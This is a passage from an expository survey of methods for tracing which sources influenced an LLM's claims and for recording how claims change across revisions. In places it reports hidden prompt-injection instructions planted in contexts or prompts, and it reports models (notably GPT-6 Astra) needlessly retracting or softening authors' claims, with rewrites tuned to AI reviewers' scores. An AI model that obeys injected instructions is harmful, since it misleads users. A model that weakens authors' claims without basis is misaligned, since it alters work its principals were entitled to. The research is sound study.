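| Article and abstract | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Leave-one-out now rates the article as no more influential than the registry entry was, although the model is given the same article as before. When one source is removed, the other makes up for it, so their effect shows only when both are removed. This is common because passages retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case for teams of models, where every member has an identical copy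 that can do the same work and leave-one-out scores therefore collapse.

Shapley values, from game theory, handle duplicates better. They average a source's contribution over every possible order of adding the sources. In the example, with the registry entry always present, adding the article first raises the probability of "30" from 0.50 to 0.90, while adding it after the abstract raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.92. The article's average contribution is (0.40 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.21, and the abstract's is the same. *MaxShapley* (2025), on crediting the sources behind AI search answers, uses full Shapley values as the standard for judging methods that need less computation.

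The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of passages, since ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets. An equal split shows that either source alone would have been enough, like the two alternative boat trips behind the BayTours row in the database example, but not which source the model drew on. A record should list the sources as alternatives, because "no effect when removed" would wrongly suggest that the article was irrelevant.

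A model can also produce the same claim from memory when a source is removed. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, leave-one-out only weakly distinguished claims the model remembered from claims it took from the passages, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Random ablations and a linear model

Leave-one-out needs a run for every unit of text, which means many runs if the units are sentences. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by removing random groups of sentences and fitting a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. Each sentence has a 50% chance of being kept. The linear model predicts log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original statement, because this value, unlike p, has no upper or lower limit.

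The fit uses LASSO, which pushes most weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two runs were enough to find the two sentences that mattered, whereas leave-one-out would have needed a separate run for each of the 98. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, for example by computing scores on a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the less closely its scores match the original model's.

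Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. If a method has found the right sentences, removing the ones it ranks highest should make the statement much less probable. By this measure, ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as rankings based on gradients, similarity of meaning or attention, which is the weight the model gives to each earlier word as it writes. Attention came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi, so it is not a dependable substitute.

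Random ablation partly solves the problem of duplicates. If two sentences give the same figure, many random subsets contain only one of them, and each gets about half the weight. But if five sentences give it, each makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one subset out of 16. Each weight is then so small that LASSO may set it to zero. A linear model also handles sentences that work only in combination poorly, because it has to give each a separate share.

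### Looking inside the model

MIRAGE, the method Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) present in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoids repeated ablations. It first finds the tokens in an answer that depend on the retrieved passages. For each token, it computes the model's probability distribution with all the passages and with none, then takes the KL divergence between the two. Tokens with a high divergence go on to the second step.

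In the second step, MIRAGE finds what the model would have written at that point without the passages. It then uses gradients to measure how strongly a small change in each input word would shift the model toward one option or the other. In one example, the word "few" in the first document made the model write "smaller" instead of "PC". MIRAGE keeps the most influential input words and cites the documents that contain them.

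The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole passage. MIRAGE can set the cut-off in two ways, one of which flags fragments that score at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. Because this cut-off is relative, it can flag fragments even in an answer that hardly depends on the passages.

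On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE's best version agreed with human annotators in 86.7 percent of cases, compared with 84.2 percent for an entailment classifier that used machine translation. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so high agreement shows that MIRAGE's citations look sensible, not that they identify what influenced the model. Qi and colleagues don't present it as proof of faithfulness. They note that a fully faithful method would have to test every combination of context elements, which is not feasible for long texts.

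Abbas and colleagues tested ten ways to tell whether a model's output came from memory or from the passages. The best, which resembles MIRAGE's first step, compares the model's output at the disputed word with and without the passages. It scored 0.79 on average, on the scale where leave-one-out reached at most 0.67, but they considered it too inaccurate to act on. The comparison cannot show whether a model that can produce a date without the passages recalled the date or read it from them.

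### ProvenAI and the gap it reports

ProvenAI, the system by Faizan and Alharthi, combines the list of citations with leave-one-out scores. It gives every retrieved passage one of four labels.

| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

A record with these labels would be useful, but there is little evidence for ProvenAI's labels. Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions with ten passages each. Measuring influence takes 11 model runs per answer, one with all ten passages and one with each passage removed in turn. They switched this step off for the full run, so the average influence of 0.0000 in their results is a placeholder. They also reported the accuracy of the answers (53.5 percent) and how well the cited titles matched the benchmark's (71.6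 percent), but neither figure measures influence.

The evidence for ProvenAI's "citation-influence gap" comes from a single question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. ProvenAI labelled one document "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation", and it labelled seven of the eight uncited passages influential.

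The threshold partly explains this. It is the median score of the passages for that question or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. About half the passages will therefore count as influential by design, however small their effects, and ties at the median can raise that number, as they must have here.

The scores are a bigger problem. The software could not read the model's probabilities, so ProvenAI compares the printed answers instead. Each score runs from 0 to 1, with changes in wording counting for 80 percent and changes in citations for 20 percent. In the case study, the average score across ten passages was 0.97, so even the lowest must have been at least about 0.65. The "hallucinated citation" therefore had a large measured effect too. If removing almost any passage changes almost every word, the score is probably measuring rephrasing more than influence.

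Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge that the scores can also miss real influence. In the worked example, removing the article lowers the probability of "30" from 0.90 to 0.50. If several other numbers share the remaining half, "30" is still the most probable, and the printed answer doesn't change. The case study shows how an interface could present influence next to citations, but it doesn't estimate how often the citations differ from the sources that influenced the answer.

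### When an auditor needs faithfulness

An auditor checking a single figure needs only correctness, but faithfulness matters when the auditor wants to predict what a system will do next or explain why it did something.

A hospital might use a model that answers questions about doses and cites the hospital's own guideline. If the model answers from memory, its citations are correct as long as the guideline agrees with what the model learned in training. When the hospital changes a dose, the model may keep giving the old one while citing the new guideline. The hospital could detect this risk beforehand by putting a false dose into a test copy of the guideline and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Checking whether the guideline supported past answers would not reveal the risk, because the two agreed until the dose changed.

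In law, an auditor has to judge the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a test that asks a model to decide a human rights case twice on the same facts, first under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private and family life, and then under Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. If the verdict stays the same, the named article may have played no part in it. But two articles can also legitimately lead to the same verdict, so the clearest evidence comes from cases where the correct verdicts differ.

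*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a simpler rule for an assistant that makes regulatory decisions. A citation to a paragraph is valid only if removing that paragraph changes the decision. The rule is too strict when two paragraphs each require the same outcome, because removing either one leaves the decision unchanged and both citations would count as invalid. An auditor should remove such paragraphs together before judging either citation invalid.

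Auditors sometimes look for text that influenced an answer without supporting it, such as a hidden instruction in a web page that takes over the model's response. A search for supporting evidence can miss the instruction because it isn't evidence for anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. ContextCite can also point to a sentence that the model misread, which helps an editor correct the claim as well as reject it.

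For claims that no passage influenced, Wallat and colleagues suggest leaving out the citation or naming "model memory" as the source. *CiteEval* (2025) similarly uses citation number 0 for facts from memory. One of its example sentences contrasts a network hub, which repeats everything it receives, with a switch, which can direct traffic. The retrieved source supports only the part about the hub, so the part about the switch can get a 0. But CiteEval infers that a claim came from memory because the retrieved sources don't support it. If a passage had also described the switch, the same remembered claim would have received an ordinary citation.

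## Claims that come from training data

When a model answers from parametric memory, no retrieval log shows where the claim came from, and a citation added afterwards shows only that a source supports the claim. Supplying more passages doesn't remove the problem. When Abbas and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages from one to ten, the share of answers from memory did not change significantly.

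Suppose the doctor reads in a model's output that the drug cut relapses by 30 percent, and the model had no documents in its prompt. An investigator with access to the training data could search the data for the same words, estimate how the model would differ without a given document, or rank documents by how likely they are to have supplied the claim.

### Matching the output word for word

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds pieces of a model's answer that occur verbatim in its training data. The system works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

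Searching that much text is fast because an index lists every position in it, in alphabetical order of the words that follow. A lookup takes about 40 steps in each of the index's 12 parts, and the neighbouring entries reveal the longest match. The system then works as follows:

1. It finds the longest matching spans, which may not run past the end of a sentence or split a word.
2. It keeps the spans made of the rarest combinations of tokens. The number it keeps is 5 percent of the answer's length, so an answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
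3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and also snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a classic search formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

Searching and retrieval took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer across 98 answers, on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors. GPT-4o rated the first document's relevance at 1.82 out of 3 on average, and the top five at 1.50. These scores measure whether a document is on the right topic, so a page that contradicts the answer could still score 3.

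In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the system showed pages containing those words. A reader can open these pages and judge whether they are reliable. The match proves only that the words were in the training data. For example, a claim that one drug "cut relapses by 30 percent" might match a page about a different drug. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

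A claim may come from training data even when no match is found, because a model can reword what it learned. For example, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on 7-token code snippets with renamed variables, but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many programs.

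### Estimating the effect of removing a document

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its developers retrained it without one document. For a training document z and an answer q, the score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. If the same parameter changes improve the prediction of both z and q, the score is positive, which means the model would probably predict the answer less well without the document. The Hessian H describes how the training loss curves. Its inverse gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the training data tightly constrains.

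For example, a toy model might have two parameters, gradients of (0.3, −0.1) for the answer and (0.2, 0.1) for the document, and a Hessian with 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is then (0.3 · 0.2) / 1 + (−0.1 · 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. A real model has billions of parameters, and nobody can invert a Hessian of that size, so all practical methods approximate it.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is rarely true of neural networks. Even an exact answer would vary with the randomness of training and can miss the effects of groups of documents. If fifty pages report the 30 percent figure, removing any one of them may change nothing, as with duplicate passages in a prompt.

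Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied the idea to an entire training set. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, then compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. The resulting index took up 87 terabytes. They compared their method, TrackStar, with BM25 on about 5,400 facts.

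| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step on a top-ten passage | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

The old search formula was much better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that influence the model. But the second test favours TrackStar, because the effect of one small training step depends largely on how well the two gradients align, which is roughly what TrackStar measures. The test also measures the effect a passage would have on the finished model, which may differ from the effect it had during training.

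Some of the influential passages make sense as indirect evidence. For a question about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the most influential passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. But for a question about the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, it was a listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, and for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, it was a page about a gaming podcast.

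Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified facts it had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then trained a second model after removing every sentence that named both parts of such a fact, as well as sentences that named only one part if that name was fairly rare. Of the 3,221 facts that the corpus covered well, the first model knew roughly 660, and the second failed on only 261 of those. The second model still got the rest right, perhaps because the filter missed some wordings or because the model could guess the answer from other text.

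For the 261 facts that depended on the removed sentences, only 19 percent of the ten most influential sentences named both parts of the fact. Another 66 percent named just one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues consider such sentences indirectly relevant because they can make a name a more likely answer. But a sentence that only mentions Warsaw does little to show a reader where the model learned that Warsaw is Poland's capital.

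Tracing a claim is even harder when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as that a function called f2 always returns v2, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. The TRAK method found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10 percent when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70 to 45 percent. When irrelevant documents imitated the wording of the question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were distinctive.

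Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two choices in how these methods compute scores. The usual loss, cross-entropy, multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99 percent confidence therefore has its gradient cut to a hundredth, although it may be the token that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the remaining signal. They replaced the loss with one based on log-odds, which lacks this factor, and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

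It is unclear how well Yu and colleagues' use of log-odds would work on a full training set. TRAK, an earlier method, also used a form of log-odds, and Chang and colleagues blamed that choice for much of its near-total failure on 19.6 million sentences. The results may differ because TRAK applies its correction to a whole passage, while Yu and colleagues work token by token.

An influence score is therefore an approximation that needs checking, and checking takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours retraining models to validate attributions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

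### Ranking candidate sources

An investigator may need only a short list of documents to read. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) treats tracing as a search problem. Its program takes a question, the model's answer and a collection of documents, and returns the documents most likely to have supplied the fact.

The FakeWiki test contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Researchers further trained nine open models on these articles and on reworded versions of them, then asked the models short questions about the contents. FakeWiki also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and style but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. A program that only recognises topics will rank anti-documents highly.

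Li and colleagues' main method, ScoringModel, learns from answers whose source is known. It represents answers and documents as vectors, and training moves each answer's vector closer to its source and away from other documents, including the anti-documents. They trained it on answers from 80 percent of the articles and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The middle column gives the results for the best of eleven existing search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question.

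| Type of question | Best existing method | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The eleven methods did not include BM25, which beat the influence methods at finding the relevant text in experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. The only purely word-based method was MinHash, which compares the overall vocabulary of two texts and so does badly when one is a short answer and the other is a whole article. ScoringModel's lead on plain questions might be smaller against BM25, because invented articles are full of distinctive names that BM25 could match.

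In the test, the collection also always contains the right document. In practice it may not, and a ranking program will still return ten documents. Li and colleagues describe a high-ranked document as evidence of support within the collection, not proof that it caused the answer. They intend the list for human review.

### Who can run these methods

Most commercial models' training data is closed to outsiders, which rules out much of this work for anyone but the developer.

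| Method | Data needed | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | The full training data, indexed | Its answers |
| TrackStar | The training documents to be scored | Its parameters, to compute gradients |
| ScoringModel | Candidate documents, and answers with known sources | Its internal states, in some versions |

A developer could run OLMoTrace on its own closed data and show users the matches. A publisher without access to that data could search its own archive for text resembling a chatbot's answer, but would not know whether the developer had trained on the archive. Li and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by training the models on the documents.

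### From an influence score to a reference

Silvello argues that research on citation by language models has concentrated on checking claims and neglected two other uses: crediting the people who created and curated the data, and tracing where information came from. Both require identifying the original source, so finding a supporting page afterwards is not enough.

Silvello's training-data citation would map an output to the items that shaped it and weight each by its contribution. Influence scores don't yet provide such weights. TrackStar's scores, for example, measure the similarity of two gradients, so they don't add up to shares of an answer. Someone would also have to decide what counts as an item, since a fact may come from one row of a table in a large database. A proper dataset citation includes the creator, title, version and a persistent identifier, but training pipelines often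 lose this information. If the dataset was built from others, part of the credit should go to their creators. Silvello considers this realistic only for open models with documented training data, and would start by citing data that a system retrieves while answering.

Another possible difficulty is that, if payments followed TrackStar's influence ranking, the compiler of the Amsterdam orchestra listing would earn something each time the model placed the Munich orchestra in Germany. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

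### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can also attach identifiers to documents before training, so that the model learns to name its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. These questions concerned documents that the researchers had not used to teach the model to cite.

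Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80 percent longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Placing the identifier once at the end of a document worked poorly unless the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

The method did not carry over well to real documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used titles as identifiers and added active indexing, in which other models write practice questions about the documents. Some questions name a document and ask for a fact from it. Others need facts from several documents, and the model learns to put the right title after each statement. The table shows the percentage of correct citations. All columns except the last are for Qwen2.5-7B.

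| Documents | Title at the end | Title after each fact | Active indexing | GPT-4.1, prompted to cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 20.5 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 2.5 | 24.4 | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93 percent for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers, but none of its citations matched the right paper. Comparing it with Qwen is somewhat unfair, because software limited Qwen to titles in the collection and could not do the same for GPT-4.1. Wikipedia articles are easier to cite because their titles are often just the name of their subject.

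Active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens of practice text to an original 390 million. The trained model needs no retrieved passages when it answers, whereas the RAG system that Huang and colleagues used for comparison takes about 130 times as much input per question. In a separate test on the invented documents, about 40 percent of the model's citations were correct even when many other titles were closer in meaning to the answer than the right one, so the model did more than guess plausible titles.

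Even a correct title is weak evidence that a claim came from that document. For the Wikipedia and web questions, a classifier checked only whether the named document supported the statement, and Qwen may have learned the same fact elsewhere before this training began. The invented documents are a better test because their facts appear nowhere else, but about three in four citations were wrong on that test. A record should therefore list the title as a declared link, and someone still has to open the document to check the claim.

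## Recording how a claim changes between versions

Saving every version of a text starts a revision record but doesn't give a claim's history. Xiao (2026) points out in *Who Asked for This?* that a writer who corrects a word and one who deletes it, then independently writes a new one, can leave the same before and after texts. Suppose one version of the doctor's answer gives the drop in relapses as 30 percent and the next gives 13 percent. The model may have checked the article and corrected the figure, or it may have deleted the sentence and written another from memory. Git, which programmers use to track versions of files, can show which words differ and guess which ones moved, but it has to infer afterwards how the old and new wording are connected.

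*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on editing, counts each set of changes an editor saves as one revision, which may contain many edits with different intentions.

### One record for each request

Xiao's system, Reactant, records changes as an AI agent makes them. It works on plain text files with agents such as Claude Code and Codex, in these steps:

1. The author writes a request in the document, next to the passage it concerns. The request names an operation, such as "edit", "proofread" or "cite", and may add an instruction such as "shorten".
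2. A program called the kernel compares the file with the last version it stored. If they differ, someone changed the file outside the system, and the kernel records an "unbound" change.
3. The kernel makes a working copy of the project, and the agent carries out the request there.
4. The agent declares which spans of text it added, deleted or transformed, with their positions.
5. The kernel checks that these spans match the texts before and after, and that the declared edits turn the old text into exactly the new one.
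6. The kernel stores both texts under their SHA-256 hashes, along with the exact request, the operation, the agent's declaration and, where available, the model's name. It then installs the new text in the real file.

The system handles requests one at a time, so each gets its own record. In Xiao's example, a proofreading request changes "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday" to "We received the report from the editor yesterday". The agent declares that it changed "recieved" to "received", added "the" before "report", and deleted the repeated "the".

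Xiao calls such a declaration "verified" once it passes the kernel's check, but the check shows only that the declaration is consistent with the two saved texts. An agent could instead declare that it deleted "recieved" and added "received" as a new word, and this would also pass because it produces the same text. The link between old and new wording is therefore still a declared entry, while the request and the two texts are logged entries. The check also cannot show that the agent understood the request, gave its real reasons or wrote something true.

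Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it. The paper's introduction went through 62 recorded states: 38 resulted from requests, 23 from unbound changes, and one was the starting text. For more than a third of the changes, the record therefore contains the text before and after but no request. An unbound change may also combine many edits, since the kernel detects them only when the next request begins.

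One passage in that introduction shows why the record has to cover sources as well as wording. One request added a description of an earlier system and cited its demonstration paper. The next replaced that citation with one to the original paper, without changing the sentence. Comparing only the wording would show no change, although the claim now had a different source.

Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for more than four months, each making at least 100 requests. One of them found a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student and traced it to a vague instruction, which had also led the agent to change another file. Xiao ran no comparative trial, so such accounts show that people can use the records to trace a passage to the instruction behind it, but not that they work better with the records. Reactant tracks words rather than claims, so to get the history of a claim, someone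 has to find the words that express it and trace those.

### Researching and revising a finished text

Unlike Reactant, which acts at an author's request, the earlier system *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) looks for claims to correct by itself. It takes text that a model has already written, searches the web for evidence and edits the text where it disagrees with the evidence.

Google's PaLM model first writes questions that cover the checkable points in the text. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages and keeps the most relevant passage of up to four sentences. PaLM then writes out the answer implied by the text and the answer implied by the passage. If they differ, it edits the text to agree with the passage and changes as little else as possible. In one example, the text says that airflow switches between a sleeper's nostrils every 45 minutes. The system finds an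 article that gives the interval as about two hours, and it replaces only the 45-minute figure.

RARR returns the revised text with an attribution report of up to five passages. The report supports the final text but doesn't record the edits. A program chooses the passages that best cover the questions, so it can leave out a passage that prompted a correction. But each correction involves a question, a passage, the old wording and the new wording, so a developer who saved these would have most of a revision record.

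Gao and colleagues measured attribution as the share of sentences that annotators could fully attribute to the report. They also wanted to penalise unnecessary changes, so they scored how well a revision y preserves the original text x:

preservation = intent · max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Intent is 1 if annotators judge that the revision completely preserves the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn x into y. Changing "30" to "13" in "The drug cut relapses by 30 percent." takes two edits in a 36-character sentence. If the intent counts as preserved, the score is 1 − 2/36, or 0.94, although the claimed effect has shrunk by more than half. The measure is useful for catching needless rewriting, but it is a poor guide to how much a claim's meaning has changed.

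The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing model trained on single sentences.

| Original text | Method | Attributable sentences, before and after | Intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% |
| | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% |
| PaLM's chains of reasoning | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% |
| | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Dialogue answers by LaMDA, another Google model | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% |
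| | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC often cut a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept the original text but left more than half of the sentences without full support. It tended to keep claims it found no evidence for, and some of those were false.

RARR could also make a text worse. One text correctly said that a television drama aired on NBC, but RARR found a page about watching the series on MeTV, which shows reruns, and changed the network. In another case, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. A revision record should therefore list the claims that depend on a corrected one, so that someone can check them.

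### Warning, verifying and auditing

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, a system in which GPT-4 proposes edits as structured entries and a person decides whether to accept each one. Each entry contains the exact original text, its replacement, the part of the system that proposed it, and a flag for new information.

If GPT-4 sets the flag, the editor displays a warning. The writer can then ask for search queries to verify the information before accepting or dismissing the edit. Later, an audit view highlights all the generated text that remains in the document so that the writer or someone else can check it again. Laban and colleagues labelled 200 edits by hand and agreed with the flag on 97.5 percent of them.

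They tested these steps with 35 people who customised emails for a fictional travel agency. Hidden instructions made GPT-4 put subtle errors into about half of its suggestions. Participants kept 23.4 percent of the inaccurate edits out of their emails when they had no warnings or search queries, and 43.5 percent when they had these aids. When an audit followed editing with the aids, people prevented or detected 73 percent of the errors.

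The introduction to the InkSync paper reports that verification reduced accepted inaccurate edits by 44 percent. The detailed results show a smaller drop, from 2.3 to 1.7 per session, or about 26 percent. The unaided task also appears to have come first, so practice or growing distrust of the suggestions may explain part of the improvement.

InkSync's flag is less suited to catching changes in a claim's strength. InkSync prompts GPT-4 not to flag rephrasings of facts already in the document. The model could easily treat a change from "is associated with" to "reduces" as rephrasing, even though the new wording turns a claim of association into a causal claim.

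### Classing changes in meaning

*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) uses the same change as an example of what an editor must not do. It proposes that authors write a "claim-preservation contract" before a round of editing, listing the claims they authorise, the claims they prohibit and the qualifications that must stay. For an invented observational study, the contract allows the claim that a programme "is associated with" lower non-participation but prohibits the claim that it "reduces" non-participation.

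Other schemes classify a change by its size or cause. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) classifies claims by the smallest repair that would make them faithful to their evidence. The options are no repair, adding a caveat, revising a material part such as the scope, recasting the conclusion, and replacing it. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) draws on an older distinction between revision, where we learn more about an unchanged world, and update, where the world has changed. Changing a trial's enrolment from 400 to 412 is an update if the trial has recruited 12 more patients since the model wrote the figure, but a revision if the model misread the registry.

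*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses six labels for what a rewrite does to a claim. The examples apply them to "The drug cut relapses by 30 percent".

| Label | Meaning | Example of a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | About the same strength and scope | The drug reduced relapses by 30 percent |
| Strengthened | Stronger, broader or more definite | The drug always cuts relapses by at least 30 percent |
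| Weakened | Still asserted, but more tentatively | The drug may have cut relapses by 30 percent |
| Scoped | Limited to the tested setting | In this trial, the drug cut relapses by 30 percent |
| Retracted | Denied, or said to be unproven as stated | The trial does not establish that the drug cut relapses |
| Dropped | No longer in the text | – |

If several labels apply, the one describing the largest change to the claim takes priority, with "retracted" first. None of the labels clearly covers a change from 30 to 13 percent. The new sentence is as certain and general as the old one, but the effect it describes is smaller. A revision record therefore needs a separate field for changed values.

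### What models do to authors' claims

Liao and colleagues applied these labels to 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all written before the release of ChatGPT. Eight GPT versions and four models from other developers rewrote each paragraph so that it would "hold up under peer review". The models received only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it came from. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, listed the 482 claims in the originals and labelled what each rewrite did to them.

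GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9 percent of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1.0 percent. It also weakened or narrowed 38 percent of them, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o and 8 to 17 percent for the four models from other developers.

In further experiments, the wording of the request made a large difference. For the last row of the table, the model wrote a critical review of the paragraph, then revised the paragraph to address the criticisms.

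| Request | GPT-6 Astra: retracted | GPT-6 Astra: softened | Claude Opus 5.5: retracted | Claude Opus 5.5: softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 0.2% | 9% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 6.0% | 33% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 9.5% | 33% | 1.1% | 15% |
| Revise after the model's own review | 25.3% | 27% | 1.2% | 20% |

One paper originally claimed that "this network has better stability properties", but the version revised after a review explicitly disclaimed it. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 6.6 percent of claims when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy and did not mention review. In an experiment with repeated rounds of review and revision, each of the four models had dropped between 24 and 30 percent of the original claims after three rounds. Liao and colleagues read 12 of the dropped claims and found that about half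 had disappeared because the model had rewritten the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope.

The labels are only moderately reliable. Liao and colleagues had three coders relabel 762 claims and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the original labels.

| Coder | Same label out of six | Kappa, six labels | Kappa, retracted or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, second run | 87% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
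| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Most disagreements were about whether a phrase such as "does not by itself guarantee" meant that a claim was "weakened" or "retracted". People used "retracted" less often than the model did. Two PhD students compared some of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers. The comparison included 46 claims that DeepSeek had marked as retracted, and the students agreed on only 18 retractions.

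A retraction can also be an improvement. Both students considered 13 of those 18 retractions warranted and one unnecessary, and none of the 18 involved a claim that both thought the paper supported. One change they called unnecessary was to a claim that summaries from the journal eLife simplify their articles more. The rewrite said that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's readability scores did establish it. A revision record should therefore include, along with the label, whether the old and new wordings are each supported.

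Automated reviewers may encourage needless caution. The students judged 60 qualifications that models had added without any basis in the paragraph, and both found 36 of them redundant. When another model removed only such qualifications, the overall scores from two AI reviewers fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Part of that drop may be due to other content lost in the trimming. But if one model revises a text to raise the score another gives it, the text's claims could keep getting weaker without any new evidence.

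### Rules for what a revision may change

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes rules to keep such changes from being mistaken for style edits. Paper Pilot is a procedure for writing scientific papers with a general-purpose chatbot. One person, the manuscript owner, approves every section, and the chatbot labels each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information.

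Under what they call evidence-locked revision, the chatbot may improve clarity and structure. If it adds a number, method, comparison, citation or interpretation, it has to check the evidence and label the changed claims again. A revision fails if it does any of the following:

- adds content that nobody can trace to evidence;
- removes a label of uncertainty without the owner's approval;
- alters the meaning of a result;
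- turns an assumption into a fact.

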